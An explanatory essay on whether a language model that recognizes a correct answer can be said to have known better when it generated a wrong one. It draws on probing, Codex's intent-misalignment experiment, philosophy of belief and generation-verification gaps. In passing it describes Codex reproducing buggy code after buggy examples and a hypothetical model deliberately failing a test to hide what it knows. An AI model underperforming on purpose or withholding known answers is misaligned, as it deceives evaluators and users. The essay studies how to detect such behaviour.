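# Does recognizing a right answer show that a language model knew better when it failed?

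## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Such models often give a wrong answer, or take an action that their instructions forbid, and then correctly judge the same answer or action to be wrong when asked. Generation means producing an answer or action from scratch, and recognition, which many papers call verification, means judging a given one right or wrong. A model that recognizes right answers better than it generates them has a generation-verification gap, and it is not obvious what this gap shows about the model.

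### Three readings of one gap

In an invented example, a user asks a model who wrote *The Salt Ledger*, an obscure novel by Ruth Marsh, and the model answers "Edwin Hale". In a new conversation, the user asks whether Hale or Marsh wrote the book, and the model picks Marsh. A researcher then gives the model two sentences, one naming Hale as the author and the other naming Marsh, and applies a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, in this case correctness, from the model's internal numbers. The probe also ranks the sentence naming Marsh higher.

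Perhaps the model had the correct judgment when it answered and could have used it, but wrote "Hale" anyway. That would be disregarded knowledge. For example, training might have rewarded quick, confident answers, so that a judgment in favor of Marsh had no effect on what the model wrote.

The knowledge may also have been inaccessible, meaning that the network stored the fact but in a form it could not use to answer an open question. People often have this trouble with names. Someone who cannot recall an author's name may pick it from a list immediately, and we would not accuse them of having withheld it.

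The model may also have had no correct answer to disregard or retrieve, and may have reached a correct verdict only when it saw both names. Suppose the novel is set in the 1970s and Hale died in 1920. A model with no record of who wrote the book can still rule Hale out when a question offers Hale and Marsh as the choices. The model could perhaps have checked the dates before it first answered, but if it didn't, it made the judgment only later. The probe's success is open to the same doubt, because the researcher supplied both names and the labeled examples from which the probe learned to tell correct statements from incorrect ones.

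Luck is another possible explanation. If the model and the probe each guessed independently between two options, each would pick Marsh half the time, and both would pick Marsh one time in four. A single case therefore can't show which explanation is right, and even a large set of questions may mix cases of all three kinds.

The choice among the readings matters because a failure can be excused as incompetence if the model could not have done better, and evidence that it knew better weakens that excuse. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, gives the example of a rudimentary chess program that loses to mediocre players because it is bad at chess, even though it is trying to win. Dung argues that once a lack of capability has been ruled out, the remaining explanation is misalignment, meaning that the system is not pursuing the goals its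 designers intended. Dung also counts it as an argument for misalignment that language models seem to have internal representations that track true answers better than their outputs do. That inference is justified only if the model disregarded what it knew. If it could not access the knowledge, or reached the correct judgment only later, incompetence can still excuse the failure, at least as a defense against the claim of intent misalignment, which requires that the model could do what the user wanted and could tell that the user wanted it.

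Opinions differ even over plain factual errors like the one about the novel. The blog essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* classes invented answers as misalignment, because training rewards guesses that sometimes turn out right but does not reward "I don't know", which any model can write. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, classes them as ordinary errors of reliability. If the blog essay's argument works, it shows that the model could have admitted ignorance, but not that it could have named Marsh. Dingeto (2026) points out in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* that outputs alone cannot show whether a model is hiding an answer or does not have one.

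The evidence on the choice comes from experiments in which models judge their own answers, probes of a model's internal state, experiments that alter that state as the model runs, training experiments on facts that a model stores but cannot produce, and agents that act against what they say is right.

### From a prompt to an answer

Nearly all of this evidence concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps. The program cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often thousands of them. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to each list. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers at the word "wrote" can come to reflect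 which book the sentence is about. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately; much of the recall of facts seems to happen there. In symbols,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention added and $m_\ell$ is what the feed-forward block added. The list $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at that layer. It is hidden only in the sense that users do not normally see it. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can save it and study it.

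After the last layer, the program multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a large table of learned weights. The result is one raw score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

For example, suppose only three authors are possible and each surname is a single token (real names often take several). The scores are again invented.

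| Next token | Raw score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | 2.0 | 7.39 | 57% |
| Marsh | 1.5 | 4.48 | 35% |
| Orde | 0.0 | 1.00 | 8% |

The logit margin is the difference between two raw scores. Hale's margin over Marsh is 0.5. The odds between them depend only on this margin, and are $e^{0.5}$ to 1, or about 1.65 to 1, in Hale's favor.

Now suppose that offering a choice between Hale and Marsh only removed Orde from the list. Hale would still lead, 62% to 38%, and a model that always picked the top-scoring token would get the question wrong again. If such a model picks Marsh, the new prompt must have changed the scores. This can happen because different text produces different hidden states. The recognition test therefore ran a different computation from the one that produced the error.

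Once the program has chosen a token, it appends that token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one, until it reaches a token that marks the end. The learned weights stay fixed throughout. In a new conversation, nothing remains of the computation behind the earlier answer. If the user asks for a verdict in the same conversation, however, attention at the later tokens can draw on hidden states from the earlier ones. A correct verdict may then rest on something that was already there when the model erred, or on computation done only after the user asked, and the text of the verdict would be the same in both cases.

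### Why the same question gets different answers

The program then usually samples the next token, which means drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the model in the table is asked about the novel once, it is more likely than not to output "Hale". If it is asked ten times, the probability of getting "Marsh" at least once is $1 - 0.65^{10}$, or about 99%. So a model can give a wrong answer even when it assigns substantial probability to the right one, and one right answer in ten tries does not show that the right answer was the most probable.

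A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The program divides every raw score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of Hale from 57% to 72%. At temperature 0, the program always takes the top-scoring token, so in principle the answer never changes.

In practice it does change. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. The company gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first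 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also affect a model's output, especially if the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A rounding difference at an early token can change the reasoning that follows, and so the answer. If a model answers "Hale" on Monday and "Marsh" on Tuesday, the change may therefore come from rounding rather than from the model correcting a mistake.

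### What a probe is

A probe predicts some property of a text from a language model's hidden state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method in two stages. Developers first train the language model. Researchers then run the unchanged model on a set of examples, save its hidden states, and train the probe, a much smaller classifier, on them.

For the novel, a researcher might collect several thousand sentences of the form "X wrote Y", half of them true. The researcher runs the model over each sentence, saves the hidden state $h$ at the last token of some middle layer, and labels it true or false. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

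$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until true sentences tend to score high and false ones low. The test is whether the probe still separates them on books that were not in its training set. The hidden states in this design come from the model reading a finished sentence that already names an author. A researcher could instead save the hidden state at the end of the question, before any author is named, which is closer to the moment when the model went wrong.

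If the probe does well, the hidden states contain information about which sentences are true, but the model may not use it. The probe's training doesn't involve the model's own predictions, so, as Belinkov observes, its accuracy doesn't show whether the property plays any part in them. The information may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, and later layers may never use it. To find out, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing the information and checking whether the output changes.

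*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a one-word answer cannot carry everything in the hidden states behind it. Much of that information must be lost before the output, so finding some of it inside the model does not by itself show that the model withheld anything.

Another worry is that a flexible enough probe can memorize its training examples or piece together an answer that the model never computed. Belinkov describes a check devised by Hewitt and Liang, who train the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can get right only by memorizing. They subtract its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity. A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, and most of its apparent success may come from the probe itself rather than the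 model. Linear probes tend to be more selective than more complex ones. However, the check was made for properties of single words, and Belinkov finds it less clear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences, such as correctness.

### What AUC measures

Turning a probe's scores into verdicts requires a cut-off, and accuracy depends on where the researcher puts it. Many studies therefore report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of right cases that score above it against the share of wrong cases that do. The area under it is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen right case above a randomly chosen wrong one, as Google's developer guide *Classification* also explains. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank wrong cases above right ones.

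Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three incorrect answers the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three incorrect scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than all but the 0.7. The correct answer therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, which gives an AUC of about 0.78. Halving all six scores would not change the AUC, because it depends only on their order.

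An AUC can also be misleadingly high if it pools answers to different questions. Suppose the three correct answers were about famous books and the three incorrect ones about obscure books. A score that measured only a book's fame would then get a high AUC, even though none of the comparisons were between two candidate authors of the same book. For *The Salt Ledger*, the relevant comparison is between Marsh and Hale.

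## What would count as having known better

Suppose a probe passes that test and ranks Marsh above Hale, and the model also picks Marsh whenever a question offers both names. Whether the model knew better when it wrote "Hale" still depends on what knowing better requires. In 2021, OpenAI researchers proposed a test for a closely related claim, that a model could have done what the user wanted but did something else. Philosophers have asked when a person who cannot produce a piece of information still has it, and what an internal state must do to count as a belief.

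### OpenAI's test for intent misalignment

Codex was an early OpenAI language model trained to write code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wanted to know whether some of its bugs came from misalignment rather than from lack of skill. The usual informal definition was that a model is intent aligned if it intends to do what the user wants. That is hard to apply to a transformer, because it is unclear whether such a model intends anything. They therefore wrote down conditions that an experiment could check. A model is intent misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and it is both

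- capable of outputting A instead, and
- capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

They offered these as sufficient conditions only, so a model that does not meet them might still be misaligned in some other way.

The word "capable" includes abilities that a model has but does not normally show. Chen and colleagues give two ways to show that a model has such an ability. One is to get the model to do the task by a method that draws out an ability instead of adding one, such as a better prompt, a direct change to the network, or fine-tuning (further training) on much less data than the original training used. The other is to find another task that the model is capable of and could not do without that ability.

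Their experiment used HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems. Each problem describes a function in a few lines of English and comes with tests that a correct function passes. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step too early. They tested Codex models of different sizes on 158 problems. Before each problem, the prompt contained three correct solved examples, three subtly buggy ones, or none.

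Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" narrowed the gap only a little. This fits the researchers' description of Codex as a system that "tries" to continue a text the way it began. A more capable model should be better at matching the quality of the code before it, even when that quality is poor. But the gap may have grown partly because small models solve few problems under any prompt, so buggy examples can't lower their scores much.

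The evidence that Codex could write good code is that it did so after good examples, but that was a different prompt. Chen and colleagues call this probably the most important difficulty: if the buggy examples were unlike anything in the training data, they may have left the model unable to write good code. That would be a failure of robustness, which is a kind of incompetence. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because public code is full of mistakes and they had chosen common ones. Their argument is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. A direct test would have been to train the model lightly to write good code after buggy examples and see how quickly it learned.

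They did not measure the other half of the test either. They assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code, and concluded that it was capable of telling whether the user wanted bugs. The assumption is plausible for prompts that contain the instruction. When the instruction is absent, three buggy functions followed by a new description leave some doubt about what the user wants, since someone compiling debugging exercises might write the same prompt.

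### Whether recognition shows capability

In the *Salt Ledger* case, the user wanted the real author and the model answered "Hale". A modern chatbot can easily tell a factual question from a request to make something up, so there is little doubt that the model could tell what the user wanted. That ability is separate from recognizing that Marsh is the right answer. Whether the model was intent misaligned therefore depends on whether it was capable of outputting "Marsh".

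Recognizing the author does not by itself show that a model could have named the author, because judging an answer is often easier than producing it. The model in the example could reject Hale because Hale died too early. Similarly, someone who cannot multiply 17 by 24 can still reject 411 as the product, because 411 is odd and any multiple of 24 is even. An examiner can offer wrong answers that are harder to reject, but can seldom be sure that no shortcut remains.

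Recognizing the right answer can show that a model knew better if the model also had some chance of producing that answer. In the invented scores for the novel, the model had a 35% chance of writing "Marsh". A prompt could tell it to draft several answers, compare them and report the best. If it reliably picked "Marsh" out of its drafts, it would output "Marsh" using only abilities it already had. This is one of the methods that Chen and colleagues accept.

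To have known better, the model must be able to select a correct answer as well as sample one. On HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts, it produced at least one working solution for 70.2% of them, but the researchers needed tests to identify which solutions worked. Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used tests to choose among 100. When they instead kept the attempt to which the model had given the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. On many problems, the model had written a correct solution that its own probabilities did not single out. It might have identified more of these solutions if asked to judge them.

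"Some chance" also has to mean a useful chance. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a program that samples from the whole vocabulary would eventually write any text of limited length. Without a limit on attempts, a model would count as capable of everything it could check. On one HumanEval problem, a single attempt by Codex had a 0.005 chance of passing the tests, so one success would take about 200 attempts on average. Whether that makes Codex capable of solving the problem depends on how many attempts it is reasonable to allow, and the definition doesn't include a limit. Some right answers do not appear even in very large samples, so selecting among the samples cannot find them.

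A more serious difficulty is that the definition counts an ability no matter how it is brought out. If a network stores Marsh's name in a form it cannot use to answer an open question, and a little fine-tuning changes this, the model counts as having been "capable" all along. Fewer failures can then be put down to incompetence than one might expect. This makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether a model could do better after some work, but "knew better" is a claim about what the model could have done when it answered, in the situation it was in. The worry about robustness raises the same issue, because Codex could write good code but perhaps not after that prompt.

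### Information available for one purpose only

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that an account of what information someone has must also specify the conditions under which they can access it. In their first example, an ordinary telephone book and a "reverse" one, sorted by number, contain the same listings, but only the reverse book lets a reader quickly find out who has a given number. Human memory can be limited in the same way. In another example, Jack cannot say who lives in apartment 23-H, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H.

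Elga and Rayo also ask the reader a puzzle question, "Is there a word of English ending in the letters 'MT'?" One answer is "dreamt". Most readers already knew this word and how to spell it, and if told that it ends in "mt", they might have thought they already knew that. Yet the puzzle takes effort. Elga and Rayo credit the argument to the philosopher Lawrence Powers, whose 1978 paper *Knowledge by Deduction* used the word "deny". In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), they turn the puzzle into a crossword. One solver fills the blanks before "MT" with "DREA". Another cannot generate the answer and leaves them empty, but can still recognize it, since both solvers would say yes if asked whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "MT".

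Elga and Rayo describe such a state of mind with an access table, which pairs each kind of situation with the information that is available in it. For the model and the novel, such a table might look like this:

| Situation | Information available about the author |
|---|---|
| Asked who wrote *The Salt Ledger* | Nothing that favors Marsh |
| Asked whether Hale or Marsh wrote it | Marsh wrote it |

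On their theory, people act rationally if they do what best serves their aims given the information available in their present situation. The solver who leaves the squares empty disregards nothing, because the spelling of "dreamt" is not available for filling them. If the table above is right, the same is true of the model. To show that the model knew better, one would have to show that "Marsh wrote it" belongs in the first row.

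Behavior alone cannot show whether a model knew better. As Elga and Rayo note, an access table predicts what an agent will do only if the agent uses its information to further its goals in the right way. A model that had the information in the first row but disregarded it would write "Hale", and a model without that information might do the same. Filling in the table from the outputs therefore assumes that the model acts on the information it has.

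Elga and Rayo also don't treat recognition as the better guide to what someone believes. They imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups but just as confidently describes a fat man without a beard to a sketch artist. They attribute a belief to someone who is disposed to do enough of the things that people associate with having it, and they reject the rule that having access to information in some situation is enough. A model that answers "Hale" and later picks Marsh is more like this witness than like the crossword solver, because the solver gave no wrong answer.

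Their account also leaves open when the information arose. In an analogy they borrow from Rohit Parikh, a customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether the shop had it in stock or printed it on demand. Similarly, someone can have access to information that they had not explicitly represented in advance. This may be good enough for predicting behavior. But a model that stored Marsh's name and a model that worked it out from the dates when it saw both names would have the same second row, and only the first could have known the answer when it wrote "Hale".

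In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the harder case of a poor chess player who makes a move that lets the opponent force checkmate in two. When someone explains the sequence afterwards, the player already knows every fact in the explanation but had not "put it together". Schwarz calls this a problem of access rather than ignorance. That describes the mistake fairly, but before the move the player had only the facts needed to judge it bad and had not made that judgment. If having those facts were enough, anyone who knew the rules of chess would in that sense know the best move in every position, and even the rudimentary chess program in Dung's example would have known better every time it lost.

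Schwarz also finds the picture of a mind divided into separate stores of information too crude, since people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* makes a related objection to Elga and Rayo. In their theory, the information in each row is logically coherent, so a person who can see in one situation that A implies B and that B implies C should also see there that A implies C, but people often don't. The article explains limited access by how a system processes information. It defines a system as having access to some information, for a given behavior and in given conditions, if the system is disposed to make that behavior depend on the information.

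A simple machine, adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, shows how this differs from a divided mind. The machine takes in two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first is odd or even, component B does the same for the second, and component C combines the results and outputs only whether the sum is odd or even. Two even numbers therefore produce the same output as two odd ones. A probe attached to component A would show with perfect accuracy whether the first number was even, but no output depends on that fact alone. A language model could likewise contain information that a probe could read but no question could bring out.

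### What makes an internal state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the network because behavior is a poor source of evidence. Experimenters can find out what people believe by paying them to bet, but a language model cannot receive the money. Its hidden states, on the other hand, are open to inspection. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for treating an internal representation of truth as a belief:

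- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, what researchers read from the representation is mostly true.
- Coherence: the readings fit together when a sentence is reworded, negated or joined to another.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model tends to use the representation, in the way appropriate to a belief, to determine its output.

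A probe can be accurate without detecting what the model judges to be true. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that told true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe of this sort might rank the sentence naming Marsh above the one naming Hale and then get both wrong once they contained the word "not". It would have found something that usually accompanies truth in its training sentences, which need not be the model's judgment about who wrote the book.

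Testing for use requires an intervention. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a prompt about someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher shifts the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. The model does not have to be honest to pass, since, as they point out, true beliefs are as useful for deceiving as for telling the truth. A model that used its knowledge of Marsh to choose a believable wrong name would meet the standard and would be a clear case of knowing better. A representation of Marsh that a probe could detect but that had no effect on what the model did would not meet it.

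A more general account comes from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which covers any property that a hidden state might represent, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Harding's criteria are that the states carry information about the property, that the system uses this information to perform a task, and that a state could in principle misrepresent the property. The amount of information has a standard measure:

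$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h).$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property $Z$ before anyone looks at the hidden state $h$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the truth, cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. Suppose half the sentences in a set are true, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If a probe's expected loss is 0.3 bits, the hidden states carry at least 0.7 bits of information about whether a sentence is true.

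Harding proposes testing whether the system uses the information by removing it and seeing whether the system does worse at the task. This is difficult because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read a hidden state, so the researcher has to make the property harder to read for every successful probe that might plausibly resemble those layers. The intervention should also leave the other information in the hidden state unchanged.

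Harding's criterion of use is relative to a task. If removing information about authorship makes a model worse at choosing between Hale and Marsh, then the model uses that information for recognition. To find out whether the model also uses it to answer open questions, the researcher would have to repeat the intervention on those questions. Even a positive result would concern only part of the network, because Harding's account is about what components represent, not what the whole system knows.

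The criterion of misrepresentation matters because it allows another explanation of the error. At the end of the open question, the hidden state may have wrongly represented Hale as the author, and the later layers may have read it as they normally do. The model would then have made a mistake without disregarding anything. Finding information about the right answer does not rule this out. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person wearing prisms that shift the visual field, who reaches left for an object that is to the right. The person's internal state carries as much information about what is in front of them as anyone else's, so a measure of information alone gives no reason to say that they misrepresent where the object is.

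Not everyone accepts these criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account of representation should not depend on the task, and it leaves out the misrepresentation criterion because misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. Herrmann and Levinstein consider that criterion redundant for truth, since anything that can mark a sentence as true can mark the wrong one. Dependence on the task is an advantage when asking whether a model knew better, because the question is whether information the model used to recognize an answer could also have been used to generate it.

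Even if a model must use information for it to count as knowledge, the model can still disregard that knowledge on one occasion. Herrmann and Levinstein require only that a model tend to act on a belief. Harding likewise states the criterion for the whole range of inputs that make up a task.

The accounts lead to different conclusions when the failure is systematic. A model that knows the answers to a test with four options per question could deliberately get every one wrong and score 0%. An access table based on its outputs would show no knowledge of the answers in the test situation. Harding's method, which treats a fall in performance after the knowledge is removed as the sign that the model was using it, would also miss the knowledge if the researcher measured performance by correct answers. Without the knowledge, the model would have to guess, and its score would rise to about 25%. Herrmann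 and Levinstein could count this as belief, because the model's wrong answers depend on its representation of the right ones. An experimenter who wants to catch such a model should therefore look for any change in the output, not only for a worse one.

### Four conditions

A model knew better only if it had the information when it failed at a task, could have used it for that task, and did not act on it.

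A model knew better only if the correct judgment was present in it, not just facts from which it could have worked that judgment out. For the novel, something in the model must favor Marsh as the author. The model should prefer Marsh whichever order the names appear in, and should also reject the statement that Marsh did not write the book. Even then, the judgment may come partly from the question that supplied Marsh's name or from the labels a researcher used to train a probe.

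That is why the timing needs separate evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein set their standards for a single moment and leave open how a model's beliefs should carry over when a prompt adds new information, as a question that mentions Marsh does. The best evidence would come from hidden states that the model computed before it wrote "Hale" and before any candidate appeared in the text.

A model may have had information in time but been unable to use it for the task, just as a telephone book sorted by name doesn't help someone who has only the number. A researcher might test whether the model could have used it by changing the relevant hidden state while the model answers the open question and seeing whether the answer changes. A new prompt that gets the right answer without supplying it is weaker evidence, because the prompt may have made the information usable when it wasn't before. The Codex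 experiment is weakest on this point, since good code after good examples does not show that the model could write good code after bad ones. Sampling and selecting raises a similar problem, because the model could have found the answer that way only if the original task left it free to draft and check, which a required one-word reply would not.

Finally, the output must have contradicted the judgment for a reason other than chance. Random sampling can produce a wrong name even when Marsh is the most probable one, so a researcher should ask the same question many times. "Not acted on" must also cover a model that used its knowledge of the right answer to avoid giving it.

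A model could meet all four conditions without being misaligned, because the user does not always want the right answer. Someone writing a quiz might ask for a believable wrong author for *The Salt Ledger*, and a model that knew that Marsh wrote it should then answer "Hale". A wrong answer shows intent misalignment only if the model could also tell that the user wanted the truth.

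## Why checking an answer is easier than producing one

A model could use everything it knows in every answer and still recognize right answers better than it generates them. To say who wrote *The Salt Ledger*, it has to pick one surname out of thousands, often getting several tokens right in a row. Judging a proposed author only requires a "yes" or "no", and a model that chose at random would be right half the time. Some gap is therefore normal, and it is evidence that the model disregarded something it knew only if the difference in difficulty can't explain it, which depends on the task.

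### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Researchers have used the term "generation-verification gap" for tasks as different as recalling a capital city and judging prose. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) sorts these gaps into three kinds.

Answering a factual question, such as the author's name, requires recalling a fact, while checking an answer requires recognizing it. Psychologists have long studied this difference in people, and some of their theories attribute recall and recognition to partly separate mechanisms. Similarly, in statistics, it is generally easier to learn the boundary between two classes of data than to learn how all the data are distributed. Davidson and colleagues found in training experiments that models learned to recognize new facts before they could generate them.

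A computational gap arises when the answer follows from the prompt but takes a lot of work to find, as in a sudoku. Here the model need not have stored the answer.

An aesthetic gap between recognizing good work and producing it is a matter of skill or taste. A reader can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write like him, and language models sometimes prefer a stronger model's text to their own without being able to match it. Such cases have no agreed right answer, so it is hard even to establish that the model's judgment was correct.

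The likely explanation of a failure depends on whether the question asks for a fact or poses a puzzle. With a fact, the right answer may have been in the network before the model replied, so the model may have disregarded it or been unable to access it. With a puzzle, the model probably formed its judgment later, because it can work out from a proposed solution whether that solution is right. Some cases mix the two. For example, a model that rejects Hale because Hale died before the novel is set has answered a factual question with a small computation.

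### A model that could check cycles but not produce them

Suppose a map shows ten towns and the roads between some of them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the roads that visits every town exactly once and ends where it began. It is easy to check a proposed trip by confirming that each town appears once and looking up ten roads. Finding one may mean searching through many of the 181,440 possible round trips. With 20 towns there are about 60 million billion possible trips, but checking one still means looking up only 20 roads.

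Clever methods avoid trying every trip, but nobody knows one that is fast on every large map. Whether such a method exists depends on P versus NP, the open problem of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Davidson and colleagues write that generating a solution is provably harder than checking one for many problems. Proving this for Hamiltonian cycles would require proving that P ≠ NP. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers have long considered a "warmup" for P ≠ NP (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

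Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used Hamiltonian cycles to study reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a language model or choose among its answers. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the end of a response, much as a linear probe does, except that training also changes the network underneath. An implicit reward model uses the language model's own probabilities:

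$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model generates response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is usually the same probability before this round of training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. A response gets a high score if training has made it more probable.

Implicit reward models often rank responses less accurately than explicit ones. One suspected reason was that they have to learn to generate right answers in order to score them highly, which is harder than learning to judge. Razin and colleagues proved that this isn't necessary. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if every correct response scores at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect response to the same prompt. An implicit reward model can be such a verifier even if

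$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta},$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of correct responses. In other words, the total probability of a correct response need not grow by more than a fixed factor.

The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then scaling all the probabilities down so that they add up to 1. Scaling shifts every score for that prompt by the same amount, so the correct responses stay exactly $\delta$ ahead. If $\delta$ equals $\beta$, the factor is about 2.7. If the reference model had a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly, the new model would score every right answer above every wrong one, but its chance of generating a right one would still be below three in a billion.

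The theorem shows only that such a model can exist. To see whether ordinary training produces one, the researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 graphs with ten points each. They started each graph with one cycle, then added each remaining possible connection with a probability of 0.2. For each graph, the model trained on two orderings of the points, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward model scored the valid cycle higher 99.3% of the time, and the explicit one did so 98.0% of the time. The researchers then had the same language model generate one answer for every graph, including those in the training set, and it produced no valid cycles.

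An ordinary program can find a cycle among ten points almost instantly, so this gap reflects what the model had learned, not a limit on computation. The recognition test may also have been fairly easy. If the invalid orderings were random, about six of their ten steps would have joined unconnected points, and a model could have rejected them without checking every step. A random ordering matches any one cycle once in 181,440 tries, so a single sample per graph would probably not have shown whether the model did several times better than chance at producing one.

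More importantly, the model could not have acted on the score. Suppose training raises the probability of a valid cycle from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and leaves that of an invalid one at 1 in 1,000. The score now favors the valid cycle, but the model is still ten times as likely to generate the invalid one. To get the right ranking, a researcher has to compare the probabilities of finished answers before and after training.

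This kind of recognition can also depend on wording. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained reward models to prefer responses that agree with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over responses that disagree. The implicit reward models ranked every pair correctly in the original wording. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the accuracy of these models fell to about 2%, far below chance, while the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly.

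Some hard problems are also hard to check. Without the key, someone who intercepts a well-encrypted message can neither decrypt it nor tell the right decryption from a random one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to show that a model may generate wrong answers because it cannot recognize right ones.

### How errors in recognition lead to errors in generation

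Kalai and colleagues prove a more general link between checking answers and producing them for base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet been trained further to act as chatbots.

For a single question, let $V$ be the set of valid answers and $E$ the set of plausible wrong ones. The generation error, $\text{err}$, is the total probability that the model gives to answers in $E$. Recognition is measured on a test in which half the items are valid answers, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are wrong answers picked at random from $E$. The classifier in this test is the model's own probability: it accepts an answer if the model would generate it with a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of wrong answers. The share of items that it misclassifies is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "Is-It-Valid"). If the training text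 contains no errors, then for any base model

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

This $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers above the cut-off and those answers' share of the training text, and is unrelated to the margin above. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is usually small in base models, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would fit the training text better. For many questions at once, the cut-off uses the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $|V|/|E|$ becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by that smallest number.

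The proof deals separately with the classifier's two possible mistakes. One is accepting a wrong answer, which happens only if the model generates that answer with a probability above $1/|E|$. The answer makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds more than twice as much to the generation error as to the test error.

The classifier may also reject valid answers. Suppose the rejected ones make up a share $s$ of the training text, and therefore $s/2$ of the test. The model must give the answers below the cut-off a total probability of at least $s - \delta$. Valid answers can contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to this total, because each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must go to wrong answers. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

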